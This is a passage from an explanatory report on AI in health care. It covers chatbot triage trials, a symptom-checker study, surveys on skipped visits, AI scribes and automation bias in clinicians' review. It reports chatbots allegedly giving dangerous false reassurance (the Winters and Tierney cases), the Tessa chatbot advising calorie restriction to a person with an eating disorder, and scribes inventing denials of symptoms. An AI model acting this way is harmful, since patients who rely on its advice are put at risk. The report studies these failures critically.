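Participants using the same models did much worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right service about as often. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

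On their project page, the researchers conclude that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial found no significant difference in the choice of service, so that conclusion is too strong on this point. The results do not show that chatbots keep people away from clinicians more than a web search does, but people gained nothing on this measure from a model that could often have given them the right answer.

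### How the right answer gets lost

Some of the loss happened because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

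Participants also had trouble using the chatbots' replies. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Some relied on tone, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little chance to suggest other causes.

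By a rough calculation, more medical knowledge would not have helped GPT-4o's users much. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had all the facts, but only about a third of its users identified one. If its knowledge had been perfect and nothing else had changed, that third would have risen to about 35% (33% × 100 ÷ 94.7). If users had kept every relevant condition that GPT-4o mentioned in their conversations, the figure would have been about 66%.

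Two participants described the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar terms, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail also missing in the case of the woman with the suitcase. GPT-4o may therefore have been responding to a real difference between the messages, although Bean and colleagues present the two answers as inconsistent. Reassuring the second person was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming however it starts.

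Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right service 57.3% of the time. Their scores were only weakly related to real people's scores for choosing a service, and unrelated for naming conditions. This supports Sivanathan and colleagues' requirement that a simulation must predict results with real patients.

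The trial has two main limits. Participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe the pain more fully or might panic. Developers have also replaced all three models with stronger ones since 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better. A model that asked more questions and ended with one clear instruction could plausibly reduce both kinds of loss.

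### A symptom checker with a booking button

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues followed real patients in *From Advice to Action* (2026) and reached a more hopeful conclusion. CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, had built Ada Health's symptom checker into its app. The tool gave each patient a report with likely conditions and a recommended level of care. Between November 2023 and October 2024, the study enrolled 1,470 adults, who said what care they planned to seek before and after reading the report. The app showed buttons for next steps, such as booking a video consultation, only after patients had answered the second time.

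The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed patients who had none. Three senior doctors judged what level of care each case had needed, without knowing what the patient had planned or what the tool had advised. Among 382 patients who did not go to the emergency department, 29.8% had originally planned the appropriate care and 64.4% received it.

Most of that improvement came after patients had read the report. In the 363 cases with ratings for both plans, the share of appropriate plans rose only from 30.0% before reading to 35.3% after. Patients also became slightly more likely to plan a specialist visit (57.3%, up from 53.0%). But 42.1% went to primary care, though only 16.3% had planned to. The booking buttons are a likely reason, because they offered same-day appointments and video consultations. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot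 separate the effect of the advice from the convenience of the buttons.

These studies also have no control group, so they cannot show whether the app or the course of the illness led patients to cancel or seek care. A patient whose fever goes down may cancel a specialist appointment, and one who gets worse may go to hospital, with or without an app.

In Cotte and colleagues' study, 13.4% of patients planned to go to the emergency department and 21.2% went, although Cotte and colleagues credit the tool in their discussion with reducing emergency visits. Some of the extra visits were valuable, since patients who had not planned an emergency visit made 54 of the 95 that doctors considered appropriate. Ada Health's marketing page *Care utilization* instead highlights that 38.5% of patients who had planned an emergency visit (37 of 96) chose less urgent care. Doctors rated the later consultations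 of 29 of these patients and thought 27 had been right to avoid the emergency department. The tool had advised the other two, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, to go there, but neither did.

According to the same page, Ada "intercepts before patients call anyone". The study provides little evidence on whether that is safe for people who then call nobody. Patients could join only if they shared their report with a CUF doctor, which mainly appeals to people who already want an appointment. The researchers don't know what 749 of the 1,470 patients did next, and they could not rate the 50 known to have stayed at home. Among the roughly 16,000 users who answered both questions, the share planning to look after themselves rose from 13.7% to 16.9%. That is a net increase of about 500 people, and nobody has checked how many of them needed a clinician.

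| | Bean and colleagues | Cotte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,298 UK adults imagining an illness | 1,470 patients with their own symptoms |
| Tool | Three general chatbots | A symptom checker linked to appointments |
| Comparison | A randomly assigned control group | The same patients' earlier plans |
| Main outcome | The service that people said they would choose | Visits in health records or reported by patients |
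| Funding | Research foundations and public funders, with support from Prolific, the recruitment platform | A German government grant |
| Authors' interests | None declared | Ten of the eleven authors work for Ada or CUF |

The Portuguese study is not independent, despite the grant, because Ada sells the tool and CUF sells the appointments. A statistician at CUF checked the analysis separately from Ada, which protects somewhat against errors but less against a favourable choice of design.

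The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bean and colleagues measured a stated choice and found no benefit from advice. Cotte and colleagues found a small improvement in stated plans and a large one in visits once the app offered a way to book an appointment, which a chatbot on its own does not. Purpose-built tools may also give better advice. Cotte and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a symptom checker raised the share of correct choices by laypeople from 53.2% to 64.5%. If the booking buttons caused the increase in visits, a health service can fix the fourth step of the escalation path (reaching a clinician) even when its tool is only moderately good at the first two.

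### How many people skip a visit

The most direct evidence on skipped care comes from a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025. In Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information reported skipping a visit because of the information they received. The survey question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, was limited to a provider whom the person "otherwise would have seen". This closely matches the definition of substitution because it excludes people who did not plan to see anyone.

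Gallup projects the result to about 14 million adults, but this figure should be treated with caution. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release from Gallup's partner in the survey, puts the number of Americans who have ever used AI for health information at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Gallup asked the question of 2,407 people, or 43% of the sample, while only 25% reported such use. That may explain the difference, but neither publication explains it. The press release also claims that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". The published question cannot establish this, because someone who never planned a visit would also answer no.

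The survey also did not establish how many of the skipped visits were needed. Some people will have avoided an unnecessary visit, and 19% of users said AI helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, so some people probably skipped a visit on advice they did not fully believe.

Other users turned to a chatbot because they could not see a clinician, so it did not replace a visit. Raynes and Maese found that 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not get to see a provider, and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. Among users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had done so because they could not pay.

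KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health advice, the figure was 42%. Those who didn't follow up include people whose questions didn't need a clinician, such as how to make a recipe with less salt, so their share doesn't measure missed care. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to say that they lacked a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

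Chatbots also lead some people to see a clinician. The Star's *Using AI for healthcare advice* (2026) describes a user named Dahl, whose X-ray at an urgent care clinic confirmed pneumonia. She thinks she would probably have delayed treatment without ChatGPT. No survey cited here counts both the people who sought care because of a chatbot and those who stayed at home, so the net effect on visits is unknown.

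### False reassurance

Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that false reassurance from ChatGPT nearly killed him. He alleges that it told him there was little to worry about when he was seriously ill. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* describes his complaint. No court has ruled on his claims.

According to the complaint, Winters had shared lab results and scans with ChatGPT, which was then running on GPT-4o. In June 2025 he had repeated dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and once had to leave the pulpit during a sermon. The chatbot allegedly told him that he was safe and could recover at home in a recliner. On 13 July, after weeks of limited movement, he went to hospital with severe chest pain. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism and concluded that the immobility had probably caused it.

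IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Preyed on Pastor's Faith' and Left Him Hours From Death* reports that the chatbot allegedly told the pastor his condition would become critical only after another eight to 10 episodes. This resembles safety-netting, but the threshold was so high that it gave him a reason to wait. Hours before the emergency, he asked whether pain in his groin was a reason to go to hospital, and the chatbot allegedly reassured him again. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and warned against blaming chatbots for personal health mishaps. He is right that ChatGPT is not a doctor, but the complaint is about what happens when a patient relies on it as one.

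Blame is harder to assign in an Irish case. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Warren Tierney, aged 37, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. It told him cancer was unlikely, and he put off seeing a doctor. Months later, doctors diagnosed him with advanced oesophageal cancer. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* reports that a hospital had earlier sent him home with reflux tablets, so clinicians may have falsely reassured him first.

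"Unlikely" was probably accurate, because few 37-year-olds with a sore throat have cancer. Like the sentence about heavy periods, it was a general truth that a patient used to decide what to do. A clinician can say the same thing and also tell him to come back if he still has trouble swallowing in three weeks.

### A helpline and its chatbot

Winters and Tierney could still have called a doctor, but in 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed a helpline that let people with eating disorders and their families talk to a trained person. NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years. It told the helpline's staff about the closure that spring, shortly after they had voted to form a union. It cited growing numbers of people in crisis, long waits and legal risk.

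NEDA also offered Tessa, a chatbot that university researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. Tessa originally gave scripted lessons on body image and did not generate its own replies. NEDA said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but it directed people to the chatbot as the helpline wound down.

At the end of May, the activist Sharon Maxwell published her conversations with Tessa. It had advised her to count calories, eat less and weigh herself regularly, which can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day or so. The company that ran Tessa later said it had added generative AI features, so the earlier trial had tested a different product from the one Maxwell used.

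The helpline's volunteers listened, helped callers find treatment and referred those in immediate danger elsewhere. They were not clinicians and did not diagnose anyone, so no tool had taken over a clinical assessment, but closing the helpline still removed a way of reaching a clinician. By early June NEDA had neither the helpline nor its chatbot, Tessa. It could switch off a faulty chatbot almost at once, but restoring the helpline would have meant hiring staff and training volunteers again.

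## Whether AI-written notes still record a clinician's assessment

The next person to treat a patient relies on the previous clinician's note. Many hospitals and general practices now let an ambient AI scribe write the first draft of that note. The scribe works mainly from what people say aloud, so its draft can differ from the clinician's own view of the case, and the clinician has to notice any difference before signing.

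### How a scribe turns speech into a note

In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes in NHS general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. To use one, the clinician asks the patient's permission, starts the recording and talks without typing.

The software uses speech recognition to turn the sound into words and diarisation to work out who spoke them. A large language model then rewrites the transcript as a structured draft note, often with headings for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Singapore General Hospital's own scribe, Note Buddy, uses GPT-4o for this last step, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

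Software can mishear a word or confuse two speakers, but anyone can check the recording to see who said what. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, says judgement starts at the next step, choosing what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely omit.

Alan, an invented patient, is 63 and sees his GP in July about heartburn. The scribe drafts his note:

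| What someone said | What the draft contains | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Alan: it burns after I eat, and has since about Easter | Three-month history of heartburn after meals | Put his words into clinical terms and worked out a duration |
| Alan: the tablets don't touch it | No response to omeprazole | Worked out which tablets he meant |
| Alan: I'm down two notches on my belt | Nothing | Treated the remark as small talk |
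| GP: it's probably acid, but I'd like to be sure | Assessment: reflux disease | Turned a doubtful opinion into a diagnosis |
| GP: we'll get a camera down to have a look | Plan: refer for endoscopy | Turned a remark to the patient into an instruction |

The GP did hear the remark about the belt. Weight loss with persistent heartburn at Alan's age can mean cancer of the stomach or oesophagus, so she wants the camera test soon. She didn't say this aloud because she didn't want to frighten him, so the scribe couldn't record it.

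Some clinicians told Cresswell and colleagues that their scribe struggled to capture the reasoning behind their questions. Several began to voice their thoughts during the consultation, and one GP described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room". Some felt this made them think and explain more clearly, while others found it disruptive.

### Writing as a way of thinking

A hospital clinician in the English study said that "the process of dictating a letter is the process of thinking about the facts". *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026) similarly describes note-writing as a way to organise thoughts and find gaps in knowledge. If Alan's GP had to write the referral herself, she would need to give a reason for it. She would probably think of the belt, and might realise that she hadn't asked whether food sticks when he swallows.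 When she edits a draft, she mainly checks whether each sentence is right, and no sentence in Alan's draft is about swallowing.

Clinicians who never wrote much may lose little by using an AI scribe. One GP told Cresswell and colleagues that experienced clinicians may write little more than "saw patient, patient is fine". A scribe may also free clinicians to think while the patient is still in the room.

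In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested part of the claim with first-year medical students at Yale. Each student interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note. Forty-seven of the 104 students volunteered to read an AI-written note of the same encounter and revise their own. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored ten elements of each note. Scores for the assessment, where students set out their reasoning, hardly changed.

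The clearest change was in the chief complaint, the opening statement of why the patient came. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the duration of symptoms in the chief complaint, and Talwalkar and colleagues suspect that students copied this brevity. Some may have deleted a correct detail because the AI note didn't have it. However, the result was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and with ten comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

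The students had already done their thinking before they saw the AI note, so the trial tested whether reading an AI note worsens a finished note. It did not test the usual arrangement, in which the clinician starts from the AI's draft. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found none that measured the effect on clinical reasoning. No one has followed trainees over several years to compare those who use scribes with those who don't. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) warns of "cognitive debt", a decline in memory and critical thinking from repeated reliance on AI, but the evidence it cites comes from a writing task outside medicine.

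Ekstrom suggests periodically taking the AI scribe away from trainees to test whether they reason as well without it. Shafazand and colleagues, whose affiliations include the scribe company Suki, recommend that trainees write their own assessment and plan before they see any draft. Experienced clinicians could do the same and let the scribe write only the history. They would still do the part of note-writing that takes the most thought, but they would save less time.

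### How much is invented and how much is missing

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, most of them based on mock GP consultations. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They also checked the transcripts for clinically relevant sentences that the notes had left out. They classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

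| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Average errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Average major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two percentages have different denominators. The 3.45% is a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and other remarks that no note needs, so the share of relevant information lost must be higher. Major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one because omissions were much more common overall, although Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%).

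These averages come from 18 experiments, mostly with GPT-4, in which the researchers kept changing the instructions, so they don't describe any one product. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 47. Another series of changes cut major omissions from 61 to none. A clinician may therefore get much better or worse drafts because of instructions she never sees. The researchers refined these instructions on the same consultations they used for scoring, so the best results may not hold for new patients.

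All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing system they were improving. They report that their best versions made fewer errors than human note-takers, based on an earlier study's estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more inventions but fewer omissions than the model's. Whether AI scribes leave out more than clinicians do is still unsettled, because *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and found that the AI versions scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5), though slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

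Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial AI scribes by having people read aloud scripts based on 11 real appointments. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, although 13 of the drafts had none. Of the errors, 88 were omissions, 20 were additions or wrong statements, and the rest were irrelevant or misplaced text.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to check AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. Of 356 drafts, 64 (18%) left something out, 41 (11.5%) contained invented content, and 33 (9.3%) misused something that someone had said. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought an uncorrected error could cause serious harm. One draft included an incorrect instruction for a patient with ankle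 pain to start aspirin. Another left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue.

The Davis figures come from real patients, but the doctors had no transcript to check the drafts against. They typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit, so they could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing. The study appeared in 2026 but tested software from the summer of 2024, and today's scribes may do better.

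Studies define "hallucination rate" differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital comparing two AI scribes would learn more by running both on the same consultations and reporting errors per note.

### Why an omission is harder to catch

A missing symptom is harder for a clinician to spot than an invented one, because she has to remember it without a prompt rather than recognise an error as she reads. Biro and colleagues expect this to be especially difficult when she reviews several patients' notes together. At Yale, 26 of 47 students agreed that the AI note had left out important details, but they had just written their own notes to compare it with.

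*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which scribes produced shorter notes, and points out that this could mean either better efficiency or missing clinical content. If a note doesn't mention weight loss, a later reader can't tell whether the patient had none, the clinician never asked, or the scribe left out the answer.

A false denial is even worse. About three in ten of the inventions that Asgari and colleagues found were "negations", or denials of clinically relevant facts. If Alan's note included "no weight loss", the next doctor would have a reason not to ask about his weight.

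Sometimes the clinician has no memory of the patient's own words to check the note against. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. When the interpreter had distorted the patient's words, one scribe repeated the error in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10. In one consultation, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well, so a clinician who didn't speak the patient's language would never have known about it.

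Adding a camera can help AI scribes avoid some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with a camera made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information from simulated medication histories, and only 10 were omissions. However, the scribe recorded a patient who was allergic to prawns as having no known allergies.

### Missed questions and a mood that was not there

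In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had seen actors playing patients, with and without an AI scribe.

The scribe's template marked topics the psychiatrist had not covered. One psychiatrist noticed the draft listed forensic history (past offences and dealings with the courts) as not assessed. Participants thought this feature could be valuable in risk assessment, where a psychiatrist asks about suicide and violence. But it can only prompt a question if the psychiatrist reads the draft before the patient leaves.

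Another psychiatrist saw a draft wrongly describe a patient's affect, the outward expression of mood, as "euphoric." Psychiatrists judge affect largely from a patient's face and manner, but this scribe worked only from audio. Euphoria can be a sign of mania, so the error could mislead the next psychiatrist about the diagnosis.

In a less obvious example, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the draft recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist praised this as a good translation, but Bokhari and colleagues warn that such wording can suggest a more explicit assessment than took place.

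Supporters of delegation can cite the list of missed topics, since clinicians rarely write down what they forgot to ask. But the software also filled in the patient's affect, which is an examination finding, and this gives people who want clinicians to make their own assessments a reason to object. A developer could keep the list and prevent much of that problem by leaving observed findings blank unless the clinician dictates them. The evidence for both views is limited because these psychiatrists were using a scribe for the first time, with actors, and the researchers did not count how often either event occurred.

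### From the note to the referral letter

Alan's GP opens the AI draft of his note at half past six, after seeing 14 other patients. Nothing in it looks wrong, and she signs it. A few clinicians told Cresswell and colleagues that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not help them remember the consultation.

The practice secretary writes the referral letter from the signed note, describing a 63-year-old man with reflux that omeprazole has not helped and requesting an endoscopy. At the hospital, the nurse who sorts referrals by urgency puts Alan on the routine list. Based on the letter, that is the correct decision, but she would have given him an urgent appointment if it had mentioned his weight loss. When Alan rings in September, a receptionist checks his referral and correctly tells him that he is in the queue.

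Alan had mentioned the warning sign, and his GP had recognised it. The hospital nurse could have asked him about his weight, but the letter gave her no reason to. If the scribe had invented weight loss instead, Alan might have had an urgent test he didn't need, but somebody would probably have asked him how much weight he had lost.

A referral form with a box for weight loss would make the GP or secretary look for the answer. A medical secretary in the English study estimated that there could be 50 types of form and hoped that software would summarise the notes and fill them in. If the software filled in Alan's form from his note, it might enter "no" for weight loss because the note doesn't mention it. The form would protect him only if the software left the box blank and prompted the GP for the answer.

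Nobody knows how often this happens. Leung and colleagues report that no one systematically collects data on how far scribes contribute to clinical errors or patient harm. Clinicians who write their own notes also leave things out, and Alan's GP might have typed only "reflux, refer". But she would have chosen the words herself, with his weight loss in mind.

### Time saved and attention gained

Recent studies show modest time savings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months. Those who used the AI scribe for at least 60% of their notes spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or about a minute and a half less per appointment. Their charting outside working hours fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. Many participants thought they were saving hours every week. They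 also reported much less mental effort, which may be why the savings felt larger than those measured.

Totals of hours saved can make a small saving per doctor look large. Ekstrom reports that more than 7,000 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours over 10 weeks, or about 14 minutes a week each. Harvey and colleagues give almost the same total for a whole year, which would make the saving less than three minutes a week.

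Cresswell and colleagues found no material time savings in their pilot in England. Clinicians had to remove unnecessary detail and add medication doses and relevant history that the AI scribe had missed. No participant supported a full roll-out of the version built into the health record, though most were cautiously optimistic about its future. The pilot was short, and some of the effort went into setting up the system. Cresswell and colleagues also cite a larger UK study in which the average consultation fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes and clinicians spent 28% more time on direct patient care.

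Being able to pay more attention to patients may matter more for assessment than the time saved. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Patients did not clearly notice a difference. Among patients of clinicians who used the scribe frequently, the share who felt that the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%. That change could be due to chance, but the high starting score left little room for improvement.

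One of the actors in Dubai, who played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, told Bokhari and colleagues that the psychiatrist immediately noticed her picking at her dress when the scribe was taking the notes, but that she had to pick at it much more when the psychiatrist was typing. This is one actor's impression, but it shows how a scribe could improve an assessment by letting the clinician watch the patient.

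Some of the time saved in writing notes may be lost when the next person reads them. Notes in Hawaii became 7% longer. A GP in the English study said an AI summary of a patient's last consultation took five minutes to read, whereas the GP's own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds.

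## Whether a clinician's sign-off is still an assessment

Alan's GP approved a note that omitted his weight loss, and her signature looked just like one that follows a careful check. Both sides of the argument about delegation rely on such signatures, either as a safeguard or as evidence that a tool is safe. Researchers have tested how well reviewers catch errors, mostly by planting some in a tool's output and counting how many the reviewers miss.

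### Why reviewers miss errors

Suppose a GP named Marta is working through replies that software has drafted to her patients' messages. A man with back pain has asked whether he can take ibuprofen. The draft says he can, with food, for up to a week. He takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

Marta checks the draft's dose and tone, and both are right. If the reply box had been empty, she would have had to decide for herself whether ibuprofen suits this man, and she might have thought of his other drugs. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer "anchoring". *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument from aviation research that people given an automated cue are less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

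The last 50 drafts were fine, so Marta has also stopped expecting a bad one. Checking is dull and usually turns up nothing, and she is short of time. The registration of one trial of automation bias, reproduced by MedPath, lists factors that make the bias worse, including time pressure, fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives that favour efficiency over thoroughness.

Even if Marta is rested and suspicious, she might send the reply, because her screen shows the man's message and the draft but not his prescriptions. If the software never retrieved his warfarin prescription, nothing on the screen will look wrong to her. Telling her to be more careful won't help unless she also opens his record.

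The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how strongly a suggestion can sway experts. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
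|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment did not test a real product, and a real one might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists would then see fewer misleading cases, but they would also have less reason to stay alert. *Black Box Warning* mentions a similar result with heart tracings, where clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases.

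### Planted errors in patient messages

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested almost exactly Marta's task. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

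At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and the average was between 13 and 14. The errors must therefore have been about equally hard to catch, so one unusually subtle mistake can't explain the result. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

Doctors may check more carefully when a real patient will read the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This is evidence that doctors don't approve every draft unread. But an edit doesn't prove that a clinician made an assessment. Marta might shorten the ibuprofen reply and add the man's name without changing the advice.

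### Flawed advice for doctors trained in AI

Training might help doctors catch AI errors. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

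The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the second group was also right in 90.5% of those, it was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, because (90.5 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 76.1.

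Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias. The trial doesn't quite establish this, because no group worked without AI. Good advice may have lifted the first group above its usual level, and the second group may have lacked that help without being misled. The trial does show that doctors trained to evaluate AI output did not reliably make up for the errors.

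A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to what doctors see. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI each judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models had rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

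A warning about a specific draft is more useful than a reminder to distrust every draft. But the doctors were again relying on software, this time to show them where to look. If all four models missed the same error, the light would be green and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

### How much a reviewer can check

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how many drafts a clinician reviews, how often they are wrong and what share of the errors she catches:

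errors sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose Marta's practice receives 600 drafts a week and 5% contain an error that could harm someone. She can read each draft in a minute and catch a third of the errors, or she can take three minutes, open the patient's record and catch 80%. These figures are invented, except that a third is roughly the catch rate in the simulation.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
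|---|---|---|
| Time per draft | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Drafts per hour | 60 | 20 |
| Hours needed each week | 10 | 30 |
| Drafts with a harmful error | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 24 |
| Errors sent each week | 20 | 6 |

If Marta has only ten hours, she can carefully review 200 drafts, leaving 400 patients waiting. A minute per draft is not unusually fast. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or 36 seconds per message.

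Careful review also uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. If Marta needs 3 minutes 20 seconds to write a reply herself, 600 replies take her about 33 hours. Quick review saves 23 of those hours, but careful review saves only three. Measured savings are also small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that editing the AI's replies may take longer than writing replies from scratch. A manager who expects large savings is therefore relying on quick review, regardless of the oversight policy.

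Now suppose a better tool has an error rate of 1%, so that only six of the 600 drafts are harmful. If Marta's attention slips because errors are rarer, she might catch just one of the six. Five would then go out each week, far fewer than the original 20, but her ten hours of review would stop only one.

Supporters of delegation could fairly say that she should spend those hours phoning patients instead. The best reply is that the tool may get worse. If an update raises the error rate to 5% again, someone has to notice, and a reviewer who has caught only one error a week for a year is poorly prepared to do so.

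### Letting the clinician decide first

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda Health's AI Consult, which works in the opposite order, using GPT-4o to check what the clinician has already written. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

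When the clinician moves on from a completed part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or drugs, the software reviews everything entered so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert appears in a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and would find it awkward to change. The check therefore has to come after the clinician has formed a view but before she has explained it to the patient.

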